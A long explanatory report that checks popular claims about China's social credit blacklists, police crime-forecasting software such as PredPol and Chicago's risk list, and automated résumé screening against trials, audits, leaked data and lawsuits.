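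Missing records don't necessarily protect anyone. MERICS found a foreign company that had a serious offence listed on one official platform and a clean record on another. A firm that checked only one platform could miss an offence recorded elsewhere. In a Chinese newspaper's survey, 83.9 percent of respondents said they were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

Schaefer found that China was testing equipment that could, for example, detect from a distance that a factory had exceeded its emissions limits. But she knew of no case in which automatically collected data had led to an automatic penalty, without human regulators stepping in. MERICS adds that a 2021 revision of the law on administrative penalties stated an intention to have people evaluate digitally collected evidence.

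This finding covers only companies and only the decision to punish. Once a court has listed Chen, a booking system can refuse her a ticket by checking her identity number, without anyone reviewing her case again. The legal scholars Lin and Milhaupt describe the corporate system as "a strategy of automated screening" that determines which firms get access to markets and benefits. Their description is consistent with the finding if officials decide who has broken a rule and computers then apply the consequences.

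Schaefer's finding is also from 2020, and six years is a long time in AI, so it can't settle how much AI Chinese agencies use now. *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), a November report from the Indian news agency IANS, describes a Chinese legal scholar's warning that adding AI to the system could create large-scale surveillance. The warning is about what might happen.

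### The law since 2022

China still had no general law on social credit in early 2026. Several government agencies published a draft in November 2022 that covered government, business, society and the courts. *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?* (Trauth-Goik and Sel, 2022) found that the draft was largely compiled from existing legislation and left many of Chinese legal scholars' concerns unanswered.

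The Chinese government's *2024—2025年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, its 2024–2025 action plan for the social credit system, called for faster progress on the Social Credit System Development Law. In January 2026, NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, still marked the law as "not yet enacted" (*Social Credit System Development Law*, 2026). According to the same site, it was not among the three laws that the National People's Congress passed at its annual session that March.

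In the meantime, the catalogue of permitted records and penalties partly substitutes for the law. Government bodies may not go beyond the catalogue without authority from a law, a regulation or central policy. The 2025 edition is valid for two years, and local regulations can add to it.

The action plan also called for a central document to clarify what social credit means, what it is for and what it includes, which was apparently still unclear ten years after the 2014 plan. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the central guidance in 2025. That June, the government set out a plan for credit repair. The Chinese government's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025) describes a single website for applications, simpler paperwork and a way to appeal.

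China's detailed rules on credit repair, *信用修复管理办法*, took effect on 1 April 2026. They give people and organisations a right to apply for repair of a bad record unless a law or central policy rules it out. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide for companies by the law firm CMS, describes three levels of bad record. Serious records stay public for one to three years, general ones for three months to a year, and minor ones for at most three months. Applicants must wait until the minimum period has passed, correct the offence and promise that the application is truthful. A seriously false promise leads to a new entry that stays public for three years.

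Meanwhile, regulators were writing new blacklist rules. Lexis China's *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026) summarises the State Administration for Market Regulation's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. After one department imposes a fairly severe penalty, it notifies a second department, which puts the offender on the list. Companies can now also be listed for serious concealment or fraud in the information they have to publish. Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026) reports that the financial regulator also issued rules in July, under which it would blacklist severe violators for three years, starting in October.

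China is extending its blacklists while making it easier to get off them. People will miss this if they expect the system to turn into a single score, or if they think China abandoned the system once the score turned out to be a myth.

### Where the debunking goes too far

Brussee's title calls the system "quite boring", and for many companies it probably is, but it can also stop a person from flying to see their family. The percentages in the official data are small, but half a percent of the population of 28 cities is still hundreds of thousands of people and firms. A blacklist can also deter people who never appear on it, and MERICS describes general deterrence as one of the system's main purposes.

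The punishments can also affect relatives. MERICS reports that some public schools refused places to children whose parents were on the defaulter list. It considers this overreach by the schools, which used the list for something outside its purpose. When an agency blacklists a company for severe offences, it can also punish the company's legal representative and the people directly responsible.

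MERICS says that social credit creates no substantial new obligations, which supports the common defence that the system only enforces existing law, but it adds that the law in China includes censorship rules. The police and the internet regulator are among the bodies responsible for the internet blacklist in the 2025 catalogue, which covers individuals. Local rules can also be very loose. Ningbo's environmental blacklist included companies that had failed to correct their conduct after media criticism, and any violation that the department "believes" belonged there.

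Officials have also used blacklists against behaviour that has nothing to do with credit. In 2020 the authorities threatened to blacklist parents in Inner Mongolia who had withdrawn their children from schools that were introducing a compulsory curriculum in Mandarin. During the Covid-19 pandemic the city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. Chinese news outlets criticised several pandemic listings as arbitrary.

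Such cases make it hard to be as reassuring as Pearls and Irritations' *China just announced a new social credit law. Heres what it means*, a republished article from November 2022. It found no evidence yet that anyone had abused the system "for widespread social control", but accepted that this could happen. The handful of known cases show that officials were willing to try such abuse, though not that it is widespread.

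The debunkers are also less independent of one another than they look. Brussee's article and the MERICS report draw on the same research into model cities, and the MERICS report takes its figure on missing records from Schaefer. *Trust is good, control is better*, a dissertation at Leiden University, likewise finds that the Party's vision for the system clashed with fragmented local practice, which gives the general picture some further support.

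Social credit is also only a small part of Chinese surveillance. MERICS calls it the least digitised of the country's technology-driven monitoring programmes. The police have others, including the camera networks Skynet and Sharp Eyes, the Police Clouds databases, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, where many of China's Uyghurs live. The cameras that popular accounts attribute to social credit mostly belong to the police. MERICS found that the police programmes had advanced quickly, often in secret and with far fewer legal limits. Brussee objects that social credit became the global symbol of Chinese techno-authoritarianism, although the government had left the surveillance of dissidents and minorities to programmes like these.

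### What the official records leave out

The courts' rules require a court to delete Chen's entry within three working days of payment, but only a sample of real cases could show how long deletion actually takes. The statistics come from the institution whose work they describe. In the *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, Zhu (2026) notes that senior Party leaders review the court's annual report before its president delivers it. The figures may still be correct, but they are unlikely to include failures that would embarrass the leadership.

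Blacklists also record only the offences that officials chose to pursue. Schaefer found that agencies can't list companies on completely arbitrary grounds, but that officials can choose which violations to pursue and how severely to treat them. According to Brussee, little stops local officials from ignoring offences by state-owned companies. Party organisations are exempt from the system altogether.

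Threats are even harder to trace. For the events in Inner Mongolia, MERICS relies on a *Los Angeles Times* report, not an official document. A parent there who gave in to a threat and sent their child back to school would never have appeared on a list.

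## Field trials, leaked predictions and audits of police forecasting software

The evidence on police forecasting software is much better than the evidence on China's social credit system. Researchers have compared the software with ordinary police work in randomised trials, which can show whether it reduces crime. Journalists have found millions of its predictions on an open server, showing where it directed officers. Patrol records, interviews and an official audit give some idea of whether the police followed those directions.

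On this evidence, the software can pick out blocks where crime is more likely than elsewhere, but it can't predict particular crimes. Trials in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia did not establish that it reduced crime, and police in Plainfield, New Jersey, and in Chicago often ignored it.

### How place-based forecasting works

Place-based forecasting marks small areas where crime is likely in a given period. The best-known example is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, released in 2011. They adapted it from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one crime makes others nearby more likely. After a burglary, the same burglars may come back to the street, or others may notice the same weak locks.

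Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) published the formula in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*. The software divides a police area into cells of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block, and calculates a crime rate for each cell:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in cell n at time t, for example in crimes per day.
- μₙ is the cell's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of crime reports.
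- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the same cell, and Σ means that the software adds up the boosts from all such crimes.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off directly.
- ω sets how fast the boost fades. The average delay before an aftershock is 1/ω days.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718, which makes the boost shrink by the same proportion every day.

Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or one every 100 days, and that θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary initially adds 0.01 to the rate, doubling it. The boost falls to about 0.005 after a week and to almost zero after a month.

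The software also has to estimate which crimes are aftershocks, because the data don't label them. If a second burglary happens a week after the first, the rate at that moment is 0.015, of which 0.005 comes from the first burglary. The software therefore counts the second burglary as one-third aftershock and two-thirds background. It adds up these fractions over a year of crimes to get new values for θ, ω and μ, recalculates the fractions, and repeats this until the values settle.

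In the trials, the software did this every day at 4 a.m., then ranked the cells and put the top 20 on a map. Officers were supposed to visit those cells when they had no calls to answer.

The list changed very little. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of its cells were still there the next day, and 62 percent were there a month later. Police analysts who did the same job by hand repeated only 27 percent of their cells the next day. So although PredPol updated its forecasts constantly, it mostly gave officers a list of places with long-standing crime problems.

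The formula uses only the type, time and place of reported crimes. Contrary to the popular account, it does not use names, social media posts or camera footage. HunchLab, a rival product, could also use household incomes, the distance to schools and bus stops, and the day of the week, but not data about particular people.

A person-based risk list ranks named people by their estimated chance of committing or suffering a crime. The first version of Chicago's list scored people with previous arrests. For each person, it counted the people arrested alongside them who had later become homicide victims, and the victims who had been arrested with one of their co-arrestees. The more links someone had, and the more recent they were, the higher the score. An error in a list of people may send officers to the home of somebody who has done nothing, while an error in a place forecast usually wastes some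 of a patrol's time. EU law now restricts some predictions about individuals but not forecasts about places.

### Choosing the right blocks

Mohler and colleagues tested the accuracy of PredPol's method in Kent, England, and in Los Angeles. Each day the software and a police analyst separately chose 20 map cells for each 12-hour shift, and the researchers counted the crimes reported in those cells. In Kent, officers received neither set of predictions. In Los Angeles, they received one set, chosen at random. The researchers scored only the other set, because patrols might have prevented some crimes in the cells that officers were given.

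The percentages below are the shares of all targeted crimes that fell inside the chosen cells:

| Police area | Software | Analyst | Cells chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts. It also saved them time, since the Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day choosing cells and the Los Angeles analysts spent up to two.

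The analysts were a fairly weak benchmark, however, since none of the three did measurably better than a simple map of the past week's crimes. A map of the past year's crimes would have been a harder test for software whose list hardly changed, although Mohler had earlier found this kind of model more accurate than long-term maps at predicting homicide. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) points out that earlier studies of predictive policing had each used a single forecasting method and had not rigorously compared several.

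Forecasts based only on past crimes may be nearly as good as those that use more data. At a workshop in June 2024, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe described a Swedish study in which adding social and environmental data improved the forecasts, but past crimes alone still did well. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) records his explanation that some places offer more opportunities for crime than others, and continue to until somebody changes them.

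### Effect on crime

More accurate maps do not necessarily mean less crime. The police also have to go to the right places and do something useful there.

The first published randomised trial took place in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. The city's police built their own model, which used past crimes, juvenile arrests, complaints about disorder and the season to estimate each block's chance of a property crime in the next month. Three police districts received maps of the blocks where that chance was above 40 percent, and three similar districts received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations. In RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

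This does not prove that the forecasts were useless, because six districts are too few to detect a modest effect and the police did not carry out the plan properly. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours officers put in each month fell by more than 60 percent during the trial.

In the first four months, when officers were most active, property crime fell by 35 percent in two of the three forecast districts compared with their controls. Hunt and colleagues thought this strategy deserved another trial. But if the best districts and months are selected after a trial, they may well show a large drop by chance. Officers in those two districts also stopped people for minor violations, checked their records and asked them about local burglaries. The drop, if real, may have been due more to these tactics than to the map.

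Mohler and colleagues reported a better result from three divisions in Los Angeles. On each of 510 test days, officers received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know which they had. Divisions had about one fewer crime for every 1,000 additional minutes that officers patrolled the software's cells. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4 percent. The estimate for the analysts' cells was less than half as large and could easily be due to chance.

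The 7.4 percent figure is weaker evidence than "randomised trial" suggests. The trial randomised which map officers carried, but not how long they spent in the cells. They went there when they were free, which was probably more often on quiet days. Low crime may therefore have led to more patrol time, rather than the reverse. The estimates for the two maps are also too uncertain to show that time in the software's cells reduced crime more than time in the analysts' cells.

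A simpler test compares crime on the two kinds of day. The Foothill division had 346 targeted crimes on 62 days with the software's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. The software may still have had a small effect, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, including two who had co-founded it. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. They disclosed these ties, and their design kept officers from favouring either map, but they had a lot to gain from a good result.

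Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, asked what officers should do with a forecast. They had no financial stake in HunchLab, the software they used, although some of them worked for the city's police. They assigned 20 police districts at random to four groups:

- In five districts, officers heard at the start of their shift which three cells HunchLab had marked.
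- Five districts also sent a marked police car to patrol those cells.
- Five sent an unmarked car instead.
- Five had no access to the software and carried on as usual.

The property crime phase lasted three months in the summer of 2015. Districts with a marked car had 31 percent less property crime in and around the marked cells than expected based on the control districts. Telling officers about the cells did not help, and neither did the unmarked cars. In a second phase, on violent crime, the researchers found no benefit from any of the methods.

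But the 31 percent reduction was from a very low base. In the control districts, about 40 percent of shifts had no property crime anywhere in the district. A difference as large as the one Ratcliffe and colleagues found could well have arisen by chance (p = 0.208; the usual threshold is 0.05). At the 2024 workshop, Ratcliffe put the benefit at three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled cells. The National Academies' account of the workshop includes the 31 percent and the three crimes but omits that the result was not statistically significant.

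The researchers had also made HunchLab's task harder. It had to mark three cells in every district, however safe, and it had to vary its choices a little because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same place was boring.

The Philadelphia trial can't show that the software was responsible for any reduction in crime, because no group of districts sent a marked car to blocks that a sergeant had chosen, which might have worked just as well. Police have known for decades that extra patrols in high-crime places can help, and a review that Ratcliffe and colleagues cite found noteworthy reductions in 80 percent of such projects. People who dismiss predictive policing as a fraud sometimes forget this. The trials leave open how much a forecast adds to such patrols.

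### The neighbourhoods on the leaked maps

In 2020 and 2021, journalists from The Markup and Gizmodo, two American technology news organisations, downloaded PredPol's predictions from an unprotected server. They found the link on the Los Angeles police website. After removing trial runs and predictions from outside contract dates, they were left with 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties. The server also held forecasts of oil theft in Venezuela and protests in Bahrain.

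The journalists matched the predictions with census data. In general, the more Black and Latino residents an area had, the more crimes PredPol predicted there. In 20 of the 38 places, most White residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the local median, or with none. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made about 2,900 predictions in 29 months for Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly White area four miles away.

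PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the software reflected reported crime and helped police "protect the neighborhoods most at risk of victimization". The company also argued that software without data on race could not violate civil rights in the way other systems might. This argument is poor, because an address in a segregated city is often a good indicator of its residents' race.

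The Markup compared the software's predictions with the number of residents, so its figures show who would get more police attention but not whether the software exaggerated crime in their areas. Suppose a neighbourhood has a tenth of a city's residents and a third of its burglaries. Under a perfect forecast, a third of the burglary patrols would go there, and a comparison with the number of residents would make the forecast look biased.

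PredPol's predictions may partly reflect differences in who reports crime, because the software works from reported crimes. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, people reported only 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to the police in 2020. White victims of violence were less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims, and people with higher incomes reported crimes less often than people with low incomes. If victims in a rich area report crimes less often, the software will underestimate crime there. Nobody has worked out how much of the pattern on the leaked maps this explains.

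The problem is worse for drug offences, which mostly enter police records when officers go looking for them. In 2016 Lum and Isaac ran drug crime data from Oakland through PredPol's published algorithm. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show similar drug use among all races. MacDonald said the company advised customers not to predict drug crimes, but four of the 38 agencies did.

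PredPol's founders had themselves calculated in a 2018 paper that their algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as White residents. They also described a version that spread patrols more evenly but predicted later crime reports less well. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said that it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. In another study, using Los Angeles data, the founders found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or an analyst chose the cells. This is a fair defence against the claim that the software made policing more unequal, but not against the complaint that policing was already unequal.

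The leaked maps don't show what officers did with them. Eleven police departments gave The Markup their arrest records. Places with many predictions had many arrests, but they didn't have more arrests on days with a prediction than on days without one. PredPol seems to have mostly recommended places where the police already went. Adam Schuessler, Elgin's deputy police chief, said officers spent so much time at Buena Vista because of other police programmes there.

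In at least six cities, local campaigners did not know that their police used the software. One was a pastor in Haverhill, Massachusetts, who had chaired the city's task force on diversity and inclusion.

### Plainfield and the arithmetic of rare crimes

In 2023 journalists checked the accuracy of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, one of the 38 places on the server. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a crime, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

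The journalists counted a prediction as correct if somebody reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted cell during the predicted shift. They made the cells slightly larger than PredPol did, which made a match more likely. They left out the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the cell, because the visit might have prevented a crime. They could identify those visits because Plainfield, unlike the other departments, supplied more than a few days of patrol records.

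Crime in a single block during a single shift is so rare that any forecast of it would be wrong most of the time, so a success rate of half a percent does not necessarily mean that the software failed. A town with 700 cells, two shifts and two crimes a day would have 1,400 combinations of cell and shift, only two of which contained a crime. A random pick would be right about 0.14 percent of the time. Software that was right 0.5 percent of the time would be more than three times as good as chance, but an officer who followed it would still find that 199 of every 200 cells it flagged had no crime during the shift.

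Plainfield had even less crime of the kinds PredPol was predicting, about 1.1 a day. The software made about 80 predictions a day. Even if it had predicted all 336 crimes in the period, only about 1.4 percent of its predictions would have come true, or somewhat more where predictions overlapped. The headline figure therefore depends on the number of predictions as well as their quality.

The Markup also calculated the share of crimes that PredPol had predicted, and found that it was 10 percent, or 34 of the 336. Both figures describe the same software in the same city, but a salesman would quote the 10 percent because it looks better than the half percent that a critic would quote.

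The results in Los Angeles were similar. In the accuracy test in the Southwest division, the software did twice as well as the analyst. It marked 40 cells a day for 117 days, and those cells contained 46 crimes, or about one for every 100 cells marked.

An officer would hardly ever see a predicted crime happen, unlike the police in *Minority Report*, who know the victim, the killer and the minute in advance. Recorded visits to the cells in Plainfield averaged about 20 minutes, and shifts lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. If half a percent of the cells have a crime during a shift, and the visits don't deter it, the officer will be there when it happens on roughly one visit in 7,000.

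The company, however, claimed that visible patrols deter offenders, which they can do without officers catching anyone in the act or learning what would otherwise have happened. Only a trial, not the Plainfield test, can show whether this works, and the trials have not settled the question.

Plainfield could not have benefited much from PredPol's software. Captain David Guarino said, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Officials told The Markup that any visits to the predicted cells were coincidences. The city had paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the cells and that a restaurant robbery had taken place ten feet from one, but Guarino did not recognise the story.

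Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make predictions similar to the software's from experience. The company was selling to many towns with little crime, but when her department complained, it warned that the software might not be very effective in such places.

### Lists of people in Chicago and Pasco County

In March 2013, Chicago's police commanders received the Strategic Subjects List, a list of 426 people. Its risk score was meant to estimate a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim, and the police hoped to prevent shootings by intervening early. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list.

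Nobody told the commanders what an intervention should involve. Saunders and colleagues sat in on 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them no one mentioned the list. Some districts sent officers to the homes of people on it, while others told officers to talk to those people if they happened to see them. The researchers doubted whether this counted as a prevention strategy.

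The police would not choose names at random, so the researchers compared the people on the list with others who had similar scores and arrest histories. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a homicide or a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list, which was meant to identify people in danger, to find suspects for unsolved cases.

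Homicides in Chicago fell by about four a month after the list appeared, but the list was probably not the cause. When the researchers pretended that it had started in other months, they found similar falls before it existed. A city government could easily have presented the fall after the list appeared as a success.

The comparison group was small, and people on the list may have differed from its members in ways that police records don't show. The study also covers only the first version of the list. The police later developed several more and used them more aggressively. According to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, scores appeared in arrest records, and officers used them to help choose people for targeted busts. The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the list in 2017 and reported that 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record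 of violence.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reviewed the later models, which the department had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop. The office was concerned that the scores were unreliable, that officers lacked proper training and that the department had too few controls. The police had already told the office in August 2019 that they would end the programme when the grant money ran out the following month.

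Pasco County, Florida, came closer to the popular account, because deputies there visited people's homes on the basis of a forecast, though they did not arrest anyone for a future murder. In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times investigated the sheriff's list of people whom his office expected to commit crimes, and found that deputies had checked on them more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten of those listed were minors, many with only one or two previous arrests.

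Chicago and Pasco County show that the blanket correction "police software predicts places, not people" is wrong, and that a system's name reveals little about its use. Most Chicago commanders seem to have paid little attention in 2013 to a list that sounds like science fiction, while deputies in Pasco made thousands of visits. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this difference.

### Who still uses forecasts

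PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023, after many police departments had already stopped using its software. MacDonald said that the leaked server kept producing predictions for at least 20 departments after their contracts ended. The Markup's data for Los Angeles ends in April 2020. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, most said they no longer used the software, although police in Decatur, Georgia, still found it helpful alongside their officers' knowledge.

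Another company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to a patrol management product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. But in 2018, when SoundThinking was still called ShotSpotter, it had acquired HunchLab, the software from the Philadelphia trial, so forecasting continued after PredPol ended.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, said at the workshop in 2024 that many of the early American programmes had ended or changed, but that predictive analytics had become a common part of everyday police systems. His account, which the National Academies published in 2025, doesn't include a count of the departments that use them. Counting them would be hard because a department may have a forecast in its patrol software without calling it predictive policing.

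The British evidence is much older. The Kent test took place in early 2013 and involved no patrols, so it does not show whether forecasts reduced crime in Britain or how many British forces use them in 2026.

Ratcliffe defends forecasting mainly by arguing that people compare it with the wrong thing. "The comparison point is not no policing," he told the workshop. Before police had software, a sergeant sent extra officers to areas he thought were bad, and nobody could check his reasons. The results from Kent and Los Angeles support Ratcliffe on accuracy. Software also leaves records, which The Markup needed to show which neighbourhoods PredPol marked.

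His argument is weaker if a forecast leads to patrols that would not otherwise have happened. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders and approved of their ideas, told The Markup that if police are sent to a place without crime, "bad things could happen there."

Cities can respond to a crime forecast with measures other than police patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers used risk terrain modelling, which identifies features of a place that attract crime. They found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces.

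Some police departments now buy the software without the forecasts. In 2022 Geolitica offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive one told officers where to patrol each day, and San Ramon chose the cheapest.

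## Recruiter interviews, audits and lawsuits on automated hiring

Hiring software rejects some people automatically, usually because they lack something the employer requires, such as a work permit. But no known study supports the claim that it rejects 75 percent of résumés before anybody reads them. Many applications go unread, often because recruiters stop once they have enough good candidates. Software that ranks applicants can determine which applications recruiters read before they stop.

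The evidence on automated hiring is weaker than that on police forecasting, where researchers could compare predictions with crimes. It consists mainly of interviews and surveys, experiments on language models outside real companies, and a lawsuit in which the applicants have not obtained some of the most useful records.

### The source of the 75 percent figure

In 2020 the human resources consultant Christine Assaf heard a speaker use the 75 percent figure and looked for the research behind it. *Your Job Application Was Rejected by a Human, Not a Computer*, a post for her site HRTact that the blog Ask a Manager reprinted, describes her search. The speaker had cited TopResume, a résumé-writing service, which had cited a Forbes article that gave no source. Assaf found other websites that repeated the number without a source, and two that credited a study by Preptel, a company that sold help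 with résumés. Preptel had gone out of business in August 2013, and Assaf could not find the study.

The figure was already hearsay by 2014. In Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014), a reader asks about something a colleague had "read somewhere", and the columnist replies that the number probably came from a Preptel study. Hrala's *Defeating Robots* (2019) still presents it as Preptel's research. *Beating the Bots*, on the University of Ottawa's Telfer Knowledge Hub, gives it as an estimate without a source.

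The résumé company Enhancv traces the number to "an unsourced 2012 sales pitch". A sales pitch would fit Preptel's business, but Enhancv's announcement doesn't identify the pitch, and Assaf could trace the number no further back than Preptel.

Assaf concludes that the 75 percent claim is "just false" because no research supports it, but the lack of research shows only that the percentage is unknown. She also found a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* article in which John Sullivan, a management professor, said that the systems screen out half of all résumés. She asked him for more information but had not heard back when she published.

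People on both sides of this argument have a financial interest in it. Résumé writers benefit if applicants fear the software, as Assaf points out, while its makers benefit if applicants blame recruiters instead. One maker, HiringThing, praised Assaf's work in *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren't Excluding Job Applicants—People Are*.

### One application, step by step

An applicant tracking system is mainly a database. Rady School of Management's *What Is an Applicant Tracking System?* (2022) quotes Assaf comparing it to the software sales teams use to track customers. Employers can add filters and scores, and many systems now include AI features.

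Suppose a payroll clerk called Maria applies for a job at a hospital along with 399 other people. Her application might go through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Software copies her jobs, dates and skills from her résumé into the database | The program |
| Knockout questions | The form asks whether she can legally work in the country, and a "no" ends her application | A rule the employer set in advance |
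| Scoring | Software compares her skills with the job advert | The vendor's program, if the employer has switched it on |
| Sorting and searching | The recruiter sorts the list by score or date, or searches for "payroll" | The recruiter's choice and the data in the system |
| Reading | The recruiter reads some of the applications and picks people to interview | The recruiter |
| Closing the job | The recruiter sends everyone else a rejection email | The recruiter, often with a single command |

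A knockout question is a yes-or-no question about a job requirement. A person writes the rule, but the software does reject anyone who ticks the wrong box, without anybody looking at the application.

Workday, a large American supplier of human resources software, sells a scoring feature called Candidate Skills Match. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the company's description of the feature, which uses AI to extract skills from the job advert and the application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also report that a score is pending or could not be given. Employers can turn the feature off.

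Suppose the software rates Maria "fair", which puts her 150th on the list. The recruiter reads the first 20 applications, interviews six people, hires one, and tells the system to reject everybody else. Maria will be recorded as rejected by a recruiter who never saw her name. If the software had put her 15th, the recruiter would have read her application. Oregon State Ecampus' *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025) describes this as the usual experience of early-career applicants, and says that when a job attracts a hundred applications, the top 10 or 20 are usually more than enough to fill the interview list.

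Maria's application could also have gone unread even if no software scored it. Recruiters estimate, according to the job site ClearanceJobs, that office and entry-level jobs attract several hundred applications, that customer service and remote jobs often pass 1,000 within a week, and that some technical jobs pass 2,000. At two minutes each, 1,000 applications would take more than 33 hours to read. A recruiter who reads them in the order they arrive and stops after 50 leaves 950 unread. In the popular account, nobody read the application and software rejected it. The first claim can be true when the second is false, and Maria can't tell from the email which is true of her application.

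### What recruiters and employers report

For *The 75% ATS Rejection Myth Shattered* (2026), Enhancv interviewed 25 American recruiters in fields such as health care, finance, retail and construction. Their employers had between 120 and more than 50,000 staff and used over ten applicant tracking systems. Twenty-three of the recruiters (92 percent) said their system did not automatically reject résumés for their formatting, design or content. The other two had set theirs to reject applicants whose keywords matched the job too poorly. All 25 used knockout questions.

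Enhancv interviewed 25 recruiters, which is too few for a national estimate. Even if Enhancv had chosen them at random, the true share of recruiters who reject on keywords could be anywhere from about 1 to 26 percent. Enhancv also counted recruiters rather than applications, so one very large employer that rejects on keywords could affect more people than dozens of small ones that don't. Since Enhancv sells résumé tools, it has an interest in its finding that recruiters' software can handle graphics and columns.

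The same interviews have made headlines more than once. *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, 2025) reported on them in November 2025, nine months before Enhancv issued a press release calling the research new. Counting articles would therefore overstate the support for the correction.

Another answer in the study weakens the headline. Fourteen of the 25 recruiters (56%) said they ignored match scores and reviewed applications themselves, so the other 11 presumably paid the scores at least some attention. Thirteen recruiters said that applying within the first two or three days significantly improved an applicant's chances of being reviewed, which supports the idea that many later applications go unread.

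For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture ran a much larger survey, asking more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany about the effects of their hiring filters. Eighty-eight percent agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified, highly skilled candidates who did not match the exact criteria in the job description. For middle-skill jobs, the figure was 94 percent. About half of the companies filtered out people who had been out of work for more than six months.

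The 88 percent is the share of executives who thought their software rejected any qualified applicants, though people sometimes misread it as the share of qualified applicants rejected. The figure would be the same whether their companies lost one good candidate in a hundred or half of them. The survey is still better evidence that automated filters do harm than the recruiter interviews are, and it traces that harm to rules set by employers. Somebody at the company decided that a six-month gap in employment was disqualifying, and the software applied that rule to every applicant.

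It is harder to find out how many employers use AI to screen applicants. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a republished Reuters report, cites "numerous surveys" showing that more than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, but it doesn't name any of them. Most American employers are small firms that hire a few people a year, so the figure probably comes from larger companies. "AI in hiring" can also include using a chatbot to help write the job advert, which isn't screening.

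Court filings in the case against Workday, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), give a narrower figure. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Of roughly 600 employers to which the people suing had applied, 112, or fewer than one in five, had switched on one of the AI features in dispute. These employers are not a random sample, the count comes from Workday's side, and some of the others may have used another company's AI. But the figures do show that employers can have the software without using it to score people, so surveys that count only who has the software will overstate how many use it that way.

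### Amazon's abandoned tool

The best-known story about biased hiring software comes from a Reuters investigation by Jeffrey Dastin in October 2018. In 2014 Amazon set up a team to build a program that would rate job candidates from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised the program did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

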